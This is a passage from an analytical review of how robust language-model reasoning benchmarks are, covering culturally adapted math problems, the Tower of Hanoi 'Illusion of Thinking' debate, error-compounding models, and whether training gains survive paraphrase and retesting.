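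The average change over nine languages is small partly because gains in some offset losses in others. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points in Chinese and 1.6 in Amharic, perhaps because the older translations spelled out English names phonetically and local names read more naturally. But it fell by 2.5 points in Japanese, where the same explanation should apply. Every model answers the same 248 questions in a given language, and 2.5 points is about six questions, so a few faulty ones could produce such shifts.

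### What else could explain the drops

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 Medium had the largest drops in the table, probably because they are older and smaller models. Size does not fully explain the drops, because Mistral Large lost more accuracy than the much smaller Gemma 2 9B in every country. Longer text is an unlikely cause, since Moldovan names lengthened a problem only from 104 tokens to 109 in an example from Karim and colleagues.

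Unfamiliar currencies and family terms are a more promising explanation, since MGSM-Pro's name-only variants don't change them. Karim and colleagues classified 18,887 failures and attributed only 1,597 (8.5%) to misunderstood relationships, units or currencies. That percentage may understate their effect, because the total includes failures on the originals and failures that would have happened anyway. The reported gaps imply that the variants caused a net increase of about 2,230 failures. If nearly all of the 1,597 failures occurred in the variants, they could explain up to 70% of that increase.

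Some of these failures look like faults in the adaptation:

- In the original of one problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip. Plane tickets cost $5,000 each and the hotel comes to $5,400, so the trip costs $15,400. In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives "his tambu man (father-in-law)" a Christmas trip. GPT-4o paid for one ticket and answered 10,400. Couples usually celebrate an anniversary together, but a trip for a father-in-law could well be for him alone.
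- A pet store has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds, with 48 legs between them. The Somali version replaces the animals with "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor", which mean elephant, leopard and vulture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a gorgor for a giraffe and counted 68 legs. This tests Somali vocabulary inside an English question.
- Filling a pool costs "$.1" per cubic foot in the original and "HTG .1" in the Haitian version. GPT-4o read the second as 1 gourde and got ten times the right answer. Karim and colleagues point out that Haitians rarely use decimals of a gourde. But the decimal point is also easier to overlook after a space, and a version with "USD .1" would show which explanation is right.

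The script introduced errors into the text. One Moldovan problem has "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn, which took her 4 hours", and a Surinamese one has ". 75" instead of 0.75. A fair baseline would run the original problems through the same script with their own names put back in, so that both versions had the same defects.

Adaptations also depend heavily on who or what makes them. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 GSM8K problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy. The three models chose the same replacement for a detail only 33.5% of the time. Two research teams could therefore build quite different "Indian" versions of GSM8K, and a model's accuracy might drop on one but not the other. The models also gave Bengali-speaking students in India prices in Bangladeshi taka, and turned an Easter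 egg hunt into an Eid activity. Their replacements were less varied than the original details.

A search found no reruns of the two GSM8K studies on models released in 2026. The closest substitute is Xu and colleagues' test of Qwen 3.5 27B with its thinking mode off. Changing only the names lowered the model's accuracy by 1.2 points in English and by an average of 0.3 points over the nine languages. These figures don't measure the effect of changing currencies, foods or family terms, or how the model performs when it reasons at length.

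### Separating language from culture

Questions written in France for French speakers differ from GSM8K in both language and culture, so a low score on them could come from either. Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025), in *MultiNRC*, a benchmark of reasoning questions by native speakers, deal with this by pairing some of the questions with English versions. The pairs complete a set of three comparisons:

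| Comparison | Language | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted GSM8K | English in both | American or another |
| MGSM | English or another | American in both |
| MultiNRC pairs | English or another | The same non-American setting in both |

The benchmark has 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. About 45% are puzzles about grammar or wordplay that don't work in translation. Human translators put the other 580 into English while trying to keep the local knowledge they require. Of these, 319 concern customs and traditions, and 261 are mathematical problems such as the viager question.

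If a model fails a question in French but solves it in English, it probably had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it in French. In one example, someone leaves home with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden edge, and returns with 200. The notes are worth €100 each and the coin €1, so the loss is €201. The reasoning model o3 mistook the coin for a €2 coin in French but answered correctly in English. It answered each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

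Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 models, including several reasoning models. The table shows how many points average accuracy changed compared with the native questions.

| | French | Spanish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customs and traditions, English version | −5.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics, English version | 1.0 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| Mathematics, native question with reasoning in English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

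Fabbri and colleagues conclude that models retrieve cultural knowledge for mathematical problems more easily in English. For customs and traditions, they think the models often lack the knowledge in any language.

There is reason for some caution about the large gains because of how the team selected the questions. It kept a question only if at least three of five leading models failed the native version, and applied no such test to the English one. If a model could solve half of the native versions and, independently, half of the English ones, then keeping only the questions it failed in the native language would give it 0% in that language and 50% in English, even though it is equally good in both. The real effect must be far smaller than in this example, but it also favors English. The French results are therefore more informative than the Spanish ones, because English did no better overall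 than French despite this advantage.

The models also gained little from reasoning in English about the native-language question. The benefit seems to come from the English wording, and a human translator may have done some of the interpretation. In one Spanish problem, a refrigerator in Tijuana costs "20 milagritos", slang for 20,000 pesos. A translator who writes "20,000 pesos" removes an obstacle that has little to do with language in general. The solver must still know that the sales tax there is 8%, half the usual Mexican rate.

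Some Chinese and English versions of the same question don't match. One question asks how tall the general Guan Yu was if he measured 9 chi, an old Chinese unit. The Chinese answer is 217 cm and the English one is 2.08 meters, so a model that answers 2.08 meters both times may be marked wrong only in Chinese. Another asks for the difference in height between the Eiffel Tower and the tallest "habitable" tower in France. The listed answer, 99 meters, fits the 231-meter Tour First, an office building, but the English version asks about the tallest residential tower, so a model that answers it correctly would lose a point.

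In 2025 the best model on Scale AI's *MultiNRC*, o3-pro, answered 49.0% of the native questions correctly. By June 2026 the top score on the leaderboard had risen to 65.2%. The leaderboard covers only the native versions, so it doesn't show whether newer models still do better in English.

### When the answer should change

The right answer to a question about manners can depend on the country. A model that gives the same answer everywhere about whether guests should take off their shoes is ignoring relevant information. *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* (2026) tests 12 models on social judgments of this kind. Describing the local norm raised accuracy by 17.8 points compared with naming only the country, so responding to the extra context helped.

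The models also responded to context they should have ignored. Adding a rule that didn't apply to the situation lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. Changing the language of the prompt changed 9% to 14% of the judgments, but about as many became right as became wrong. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish between the two, so a test of cultural judgment needs a correct answer for each version of the question.

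## Making problems harder

Accuracy should fall when a problem gets harder, so a lower score is weak evidence by itself, unlike a lower score after a paraphrase. Stronger evidence comes from where accuracy starts to fall, how steeply it falls, and whether ordinary slips could explain the drop.

Researchers make problems harder in several ways, which test different things. Adding steps, as GSM-Symbolic did with extra clauses, tests how long a model can go without a mistake. Researchers can also edit a problem so that the usual method fails, which tests whether the model works from the question it was given or repeats a familiar solution. Or they can leave the problem unchanged and surround it with a lot of other text, to test whether the model can still solve it.

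### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of longer problems, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They used puzzles because a puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules. They also distrusted published mathematics problems, because people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME but models did worse, possibly because they had trained on the older problems.

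They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping** has $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a line with one empty space between them. The two colors must swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
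- **River Crossing** has $n$ actors and their $n$ agents, who share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World** asks for a set of stacked blocks in a new arrangement.

The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. The models made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

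On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well without a long reasoning trace as with one, and sometimes better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, accuracy fell to nearly zero either way, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. That is a much larger drop than the one-fifth loss of accuracy that defined the collapse point earlier. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves.

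The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but they became shorter again near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly far from the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a limit on how well these models can use extra computation. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead considers it good judgment to look for an alternative to writing out thousands of moves by hand. Trace length can't show which explanation is right, because a model could write less either when it loses track of the solution or when it avoids writing out every move.

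Another result seems more damaging. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and the model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm.

### How small slips add up to a cliff

A steep fall in Tower of Hanoi doesn't require any change in ability. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

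$$P(n) = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time solves the puzzle about 90% of the time with 10 disks and 4% of the time with 15. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success, which falls from 66% with 12 disks to 44% with 13 and 19% with 14. Accuracy seems to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, but it declines smoothly when plotted against the number of moves, losing about a tenth of its remaining value every thousand moves.

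A better test is to estimate the error rate per move from small puzzles and check whether accuracy on large ones falls faster than that rate predicts. The Apple results allow a rough version of this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, and its failed attempts should have gone wrong around move 120 on average.

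Failures with eight disks typically came at around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with 10. The error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. A constant error rate would also make accuracy fall sharply as disks were added, but probably not with so few disks.

River Crossing is stronger evidence of a planning failure because its solution is only 11 moves long. For independent slips to ruin 95% of attempts, the model would have to get about one move in four wrong, which is too many to count as slips.

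### The comment and Apple's reply

A few days after the Apple paper came out, a short rebuttal titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) went viral. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The rebuttal makes three main objections.

A model that lists every move may run out of output space, or may stop early to save it. Lawsen quotes a model that stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continues. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not 13.

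Lawsen also objects to the scoring, since a program that checks lists of moves can't distinguish a model that can't solve the puzzle from one that can but doesn't write out every move. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is far harder to find than a valid one, but the checker accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have been working on a harder problem than the one being scored.

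The most serious objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, so every attempt at those puzzles counted as a failure. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was unsolvable, but gives no example of a model doing so.

In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he gives no exact figures and ran too few trials for a firm result. The test shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out themselves, because the program is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools in the same way, arguing that standard solutions are probably in the training data.

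The comment also contained errors. Its first version assumed that models write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would make them reach the token limit at about seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models usually go straight to the final list. Lawsen accepted this in the revised version and also corrected a confusion between 5 and 10 tokens per move. With the corrected figures, eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the token limit can't explain the failures there. Lawsen's fallback explanation is that models stop before reaching the limit, but that doesn't explain an illegal move 40 moves in.

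Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen admitting that he had meant it as obvious satire but that it looked to others like a normal submission. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as a joke full of errors. But Kellogg notes that it had found real problems, and Lawsen's intent doesn't affect whether his argument about solvability is correct.

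Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argue, correctly, that the main findings still hold because the models failed at sizes well below those.

Their reply about random slips is less convincing. They reran R1 at temperature zero, and accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier, at eight disks, where the model with sampling still solved 18.2%. But a model at temperature zero can still make the same wrong move every time, and such errors compound over a long solution just as random ones do.

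### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving the model ten attempts at each size. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model easily solved those with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although the accuracy of most models in the Apple study had already collapsed at three pairs. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings.

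That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat. Every actor stays with their own agent, so every crossing is safe. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. The hard cases were four and especially five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work and none follows such a simple pattern.

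The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Other puzzles are also hardest at intermediate settings. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false variables must satisfy many three-part conditions, random examples are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable. With fewer conditions, a solution is easy to find, and with many more, it is usually easy to show that none exists. Researchers who varied only the puzzle's size could miss such a peak or mistake it for a limit of the model.

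For Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and passed the resulting position to the next request. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often repeating legal moves without finishing the puzzle. No single answer was long, so output length can't fully explain the failures. But errors can still compound from one request to the next, so the result doesn't show that the larger puzzle was beyond the model.

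In contrast, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and asked for one move per request. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes.

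If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3}.$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting. Voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, which raises the chance of solving the whole puzzle to about 99.9%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but some positions were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of votes.

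Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate per move for several models and found that it stayed about the same as they added disks. The rising error rate in the Apple results may therefore come more from working through a long solution in one answer than from the size of the puzzle.

The reason Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with short requests is less clear, but the most likely one is that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues largely reused Apple's prompts, which describe the rules but not a strategy. Shojaee and colleagues supplied the strategy but asked for the whole solution at once. The models may need both the strategy and short requests, and voting can then remove the remaining errors. Confirming this would require varying the strategy, request length and voting separately on the same model.

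### Errors that build up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a reason why errors might become more frequent in a long answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels so that the models could not rely on a memorized solution, and the prompt gave a rule for working out each move. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

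Accuracy still fell as $c$ grew. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention is slightly off at each point, that these small errors build up over the text, and that the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. This leads to the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. The parameter $r$ reflects the noise per token, and $q$ is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

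The table compares this with independent slips, using $r = 0.0001$ and a slip rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Errors that build up | Independent slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When errors build up, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula for accumulating errors on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while the formula for independent errors did not. The simple calculation for Tower of Hanoi therefore probably understates how sharply accuracy falls when a model writes the whole solution in one go.

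The good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit a smooth decline even if the explanation is wrong. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked once the prompt required a digit-by-digit procedure. This suggests the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse in Tower of Hanoi is not a failure of reasoning, because the prompt gives the rule, which leaves nothing to reason out. Shojaee and colleagues had made much the same observation, that supplying the algorithm doesn't help, but concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps. The two papers disagree mainly about whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning. Critics of GSM-Symbolic raised the same question about arithmetic.

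Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also looked for steep drops in accuracy, this time in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, they tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half past some level of difficulty. They assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so they take an abrupt fall as a sign of shortcuts learned from the training data.

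But they also give the formula for compounding slips and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so accuracy would also fall abruptly for a solver who uses the right algorithm but occasionally slips. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy declines most steeply, but every falling curve has such a point, including the smooth one for a model that is right 99.99% of the time. Finding one therefore isn't evidence of a change in how the model works.

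### When the usual method stops working

A problem can also become harder without becoming longer. For positive $x$, a standard inequality shows that the smallest value of $x + 4/x$ is 4, at $x = 2$. Changing the 4 in the question to a 9 changes the answer to 6 but not the method. Adding the condition that $x$ is at least 3 to the original question seems an equally small edit, but it excludes $x = 2$. The smallest value is then $3 + 4/3$, or about 4.33, and a model that applies the inequality without checking the condition will get it wrong.

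In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by editing each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, in two ways. The simple edit kept the original method of solution, and the hard edit made it fail. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.49 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. These are net losses of 46 and 36 problems, which are too large to be chance.

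Huang and colleagues describe a form of memorization that changing a problem's numbers would not reveal. The model has learned a technique rather than an answer, and applies it without checking whether it fits. Showing the model the original problem as a worked example made this worse, even though a worked example of a related problem would normally help.

The drop in accuracy doesn't measure this fault directly, since some of the edited problems are also more difficult. The clearest evidence of the fault is a wrong answer that the old method would give, such as 4 in the example above. Counting those answers separately would show how much of the drop comes from reusing the old method.

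Both models are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. More recent evidence about unfamiliar mathematics comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. A model seems unlikely to reach 97.6% by repeating familiar solutions. But FrontierMath has no matched pairs of problems, so it can't measure how often a model still applies the wrong technique to a question that resembles a familiar one.

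### Several problems in one prompt

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, the source of the scrambled competition problems discussed earlier, also includes a test with unscrambled text. The prompt contains several unrelated AIME problems, which the model solves in order, and only the last answer is scored. The last problem is no harder in itself, but when the model reaches it, the context already contains the earlier problems and the reasoning about them.

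This avoids the main difficulty with Tower of Hanoi, because a mistake on the first problem doesn't make the answer to the fourth wrong. Compounding errors therefore can't explain a lower score.

All five open models (7 billion to 120 billion parameters) became less accurate on the last problem as more problems came before it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but because of the cost they were tested only with one problem and with four.

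Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to diluted attention. In three of the open models, they found that 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and later layers went to the three earlier problems and their solutions while the model was solving the fourth. That share may not be large, because the earlier material probably made up most of the text by then and so received little attention for its length. The measurement also doesn't show that this attention caused the errors.

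The token limit may explain part of the decline. The models could write up to 128,000 tokens, but some answers reached the limit, and a model that uses up its tokens on the first three problems never finishes the fourth. Models may also be less thorough when a prompt asks for several answers. Putting the target problem first and, separately, replacing the earlier problems with the same amount of ordinary text would help to distinguish these explanations.

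Even so, the result fits the evidence from Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell when the models worked through a long text of their own, and Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by starting afresh for every move. Golikov and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a model would summarize its progress and discard its earlier working before continuing.

### From thresholds to time horizons

The 2025 thresholds describe particular models in particular set-ups. One way to track how far they have moved since is to expect accuracy to fall and measure where it does. METR does this by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling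 about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The same measure works for Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right has an even chance of completing about 6,900 moves without an error, which puts its horizon between 12 and 13 disks. Halving the error rate doubles the number of moves but adds only one disk. Steady progress can therefore look slower when measured in disks than when measured in hours.

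A model working on METR's software tasks can run its code, notice a mistake and fix it, whereas one illegal move ends an attempt at Tower of Hanoi. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that a model could list 32,767 moves without a mistake, but it does show that failing to do so is weak evidence of how much useful work the model can complete.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for many uses. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

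## Stability across training stages and model generations

A gain from training should carry over to paraphrases, new numbers, other languages and new exams if the model has learned to solve a type of problem, but much of it should disappear if the model has only learned the benchmark's own questions or format. Testing the same model on these variations before and after training is therefore the most direct way to find out which explains a higher score.

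### Before and after training

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to solve problems, by methods such as these:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, and learns to predict each next token in them.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely.
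- In on-policy distillation, the model also writes its own solutions, but a stronger model supplies the probabilities it should give to each possible next token.

*Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compared three small open models at three training stages, using 60 problems from AIME and 40 from AMC, an easier competition. Each problem had three paraphrases, three versions with the numbers rearranged and five translations. The models attempted each original problem 48 times and each variant 16 times.

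The researchers trained the fine-tuned models themselves, mainly on solutions by DeepSeek R1. The final models are the developers' releases, which had gone through on-policy distillation (the two Qwen3 models) or reinforcement learning (DSMath-7B). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and stage | Accuracy, single attempt | Solved in all three paraphrases | Solved in at least one | Estimate for three batches of reruns |
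| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.5 | 26 | 53 | 19–34 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 38.7 | 58 | 75 | 49–63 |
| Qwen3-4B, final | 68.4 | 84 | 89 | 81–86 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 12.8 | 33 | 55 | 32–41 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 46.5 | 65 | 81 | 67–75 |
| Qwen3-8B, final | 69.6 | 87 | 90 | 87–89 |
| DSMath-7B, base | 1.1 | 5 | 22 | 0–7 |
| DSMath-7B, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 21 | 46 | 9–29 |
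| DSMath-7B, final | 9.7 | 20 | 45 | 5–23 |

The Qwen3 models became far more consistent on a measure that is very sensitive to accuracy, because it counts a paraphrase as solved if any of the 16 attempts is right. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts, whatever the wording, has an 18% chance of solving all three paraphrases and a 91% chance of solving at least one. If training raises its accuracy to 20%, the chance of solving all three increases to 92%, even though wording still has no effect.

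Reruns of the original question show how much of the rise has this cause. Li and colleagues split the 48 attempts at each original into three batches of 16 and counted the problems solved in every batch. They found the same pattern as for paraphrases. Their success rates also give a rough range for the result. If $a$ is the share of problems solved within 16 attempts and $b$ the share solved within 48, the share solved in all three batches should lie between

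$$3a - 2b \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3a-b}{2}.$$

For the Qwen3-4B base model, $a$ is 39% and $b$ is 49%, which gives a range of 19% to 34%. Eight of the nine paraphrase results fall inside the ranges in the table's last column, and the ninth is 2 points below its range. So the models had about as much trouble with the paraphrases as they would have had with the original question repeated. Training made the Qwen3 models much better at solving these problems, and the improvement carried over to new wording, but there is little sign that it removed a separate sensitivity to wording.

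For DSMath-7B, the share solved in all three paraphrases was 21% after fine-tuning and 20% in the final model. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made this model's first attempts better without making its successes more robust. That may be true of this model, but the contrast with Qwen3 says little about reinforcement learning in general:

- Accuracy hardly rose either. It went from 17.0% to 22.8% on the AMC problems and from 1.1% to 1.0% on AIME, so there was little improvement for consistency to follow.
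- DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its own fine-tuned model, not to the one in the table. The two rows are therefore not a true before and after.
- The final Qwen3 models had no reinforcement learning, and no model in the study went through both methods. Any difference could come from the base model, the training data or the teacher.

The results for supervised fine-tuning are firmer, because they compare the same base model before and after. Fine-tuning raised accuracy and consistency in all three models. The gains extended to other languages, although the training data were mostly English. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Icelandic rose from 2.9% to 38.6% with fine-tuning. The final model scored 65.0% in Icelandic, close to its 69.3% in English, but only 43.2% in Swahili.

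Some researchers argue that this kind of training teaches models nothing new and only makes them quicker to find solutions that the base model would reach with enough attempts. This is largely true on the AMC problems, where the base models solved 90% to 100% within 224 attempts spread over all the versions. But on AIME, the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved rose from 47% in the base model to 77% after fine-tuning and 90% in the final model. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's 47%, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and the model gave about 26 different answers per problem in 48 attempts.

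### Training on paraphrases

Developers can also train models directly for stability. Choi fine-tuned three small models on multiple-choice questions paired with paraphrases, prompting them to restate the question and check that the same option was still correct before answering. The table shows the results on held-out questions. The spread is the average standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings of a question, converted from XParaCon into percentage points.

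| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
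| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Mathematical accuracy and stability under rewording can evidently move in opposite directions. In mathematics, Llama became more stable but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less stable.

Even the gain in stability may be smaller than it looks. The fine-tuned models answered with the special prompt and the untrained models with an ordinary one, so the prompt alone could account for some of the improvement. Llama also has an advantage because Choi kept only the questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, and almost any change to the model would make it look steadier on those questions. The results for Qwen3 and Mistral don't have this selection problem, and their improvements are smaller.

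All the test questions came from the same four collections as the training questions, and only the wording varied. The experiment therefore can't show that paraphrase training improves reasoning more generally. A better test would give the trained models problems with new numbers, or problems edited so that the usual method fails.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning requires no training, but it improves accuracy more than stability. When Romanou and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5, the written reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But it reduced the accuracy drop from damaged words by only about 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5, which graded the reasoning traces, found worse reasoning on the damaged questions, which may be why reasoning gave so little protection.

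### Gains that shrink on retesting

Some reported gains disappear even without a perturbation. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open reasoning models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. Each exam has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

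The evaluation included the 2024 exam, which developers often used to report progress, and the 2025 exam. The table shows how many points each model gained over the model it started from.

| Trained model | Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
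| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

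The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the retest the models' gains on AIME were too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. DeepScaleR's gains were more than three standard errors on both exams.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit and that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better. LIMR and Oat-Zero are the clearest examples of overfitting, since their gains vanished on the 2025 exam. But both models could write only 4,096 tokens, which may have kept them from solving the harder 2025 problems regardless of what they had learned. Oat-Zero also gained 14.8 points on OlympiadBench, a different set of competition problems, so its improvement was not limited to the 2024 exam. FastCuRL is a weak example of overfitting, because its gain in 2025 was still about 2.3 standard errors.

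The comparison between the two methods is also unfair, because OpenThinker and s1.1 trained on solutions by DeepSeek R1, a far stronger model, while the models trained by reinforcement learning had to find their own. Open Reasoner Zero's gain carried over almost in full, so reinforcement learning can generalize. These are all small models from early 2025, and we can infer little from the results about how the leading companies train theirs now.

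### Newer and larger models

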